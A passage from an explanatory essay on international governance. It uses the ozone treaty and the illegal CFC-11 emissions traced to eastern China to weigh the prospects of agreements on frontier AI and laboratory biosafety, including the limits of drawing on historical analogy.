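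A more serious violation came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. Countries had reported almost no production, so someone was making it illegally. Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, global emissions were back near their earlier level.

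The violators were companies breaking Chinese law, so China could act without admitting that the state had cheated. The treaty's own reporting system had not revealed the violations. The evidence came from independent scientists, who could measure the gas without entering the factories.

### What AI and biotechnology share with CFCs

| Condition | Frontier AI | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade limits on outsiders** | Possible for chips and access to markets, but the leading supplier opposes global rules | Possible for DNA and some equipment |
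| **Money for poorer states** | Would pay for testing and emergency staff, but would not restrain the leaders | Would make laboratories safer |
| **Substitutes** | Good for some uses, missing at the frontier | Weakened or harmless organisms can replace dangerous ones in some research |
| **Detection from outside** | Works for large data centres, but not for the work inside them | Usually works only after people fall ill |

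The largest difference between the ozone treaty and a treaty on AI is the availability of substitutes. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, and a business that wants a customer service agent may be content with a weaker model that has passed safety tests. But a developer racing to build the most capable model wants the ability that an agreement would limit. A treaty on AI could copy the ozone treaty most closely where a safer method does the same job, such as testing models in an environment with no internet connection.

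Governments' support for an agreement depends as much on what they expect to gain as on the science. The American government saw large benefits from controlling CFCs even if other countries refused to, but it now sees global AI rules as a threat to innovation. An accident or cheaper safeguards could change that view.

In biotechnology, an agreement on laboratory safety has better prospects than one on research with dangerous pathogens. Paying for better equipment and training helps the recipient as well as its neighbours, so it requires little sacrifice. The agreement would be shallow in the sense that most governments already want safe laboratories, but it could still have a large effect in countries that want them and cannot afford them. Downs and colleagues' theory is mainly about states that are tempted to cheat, so it applies less when the obstacle is money.

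### The limits of historical analogy

There are too few cases to show which conditions an agreement needs to succeed. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but there have been only a handful of serious attempts to control a dangerous technology worldwide, so most combinations have never occurred. Even a long record may lack a comparison group. Every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), for example, so there are no American non-members to compare with its members.

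People also choose their examples after they know how each agreement turned out. Supporters of an AI treaty cite the agreement to protect the ozone layer, and opponents cite the Soviet weapons programme that the BWC failed to stop. A fairer method would list the relevant agreements first, including those that negotiators abandoned, and then look at the results. The 2022 synthesis comes closer, but it could include only treaties that someone had studied, and none of them governed anything like frontier AI.

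The older technologies also changed slowly. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and the CFC-11 molecule did not change in that time. When its emissions later rose, scientists took more than five years to report the increase. AI models change so much within months that an agreement with fixed technical limits could be out of date before it took effect.
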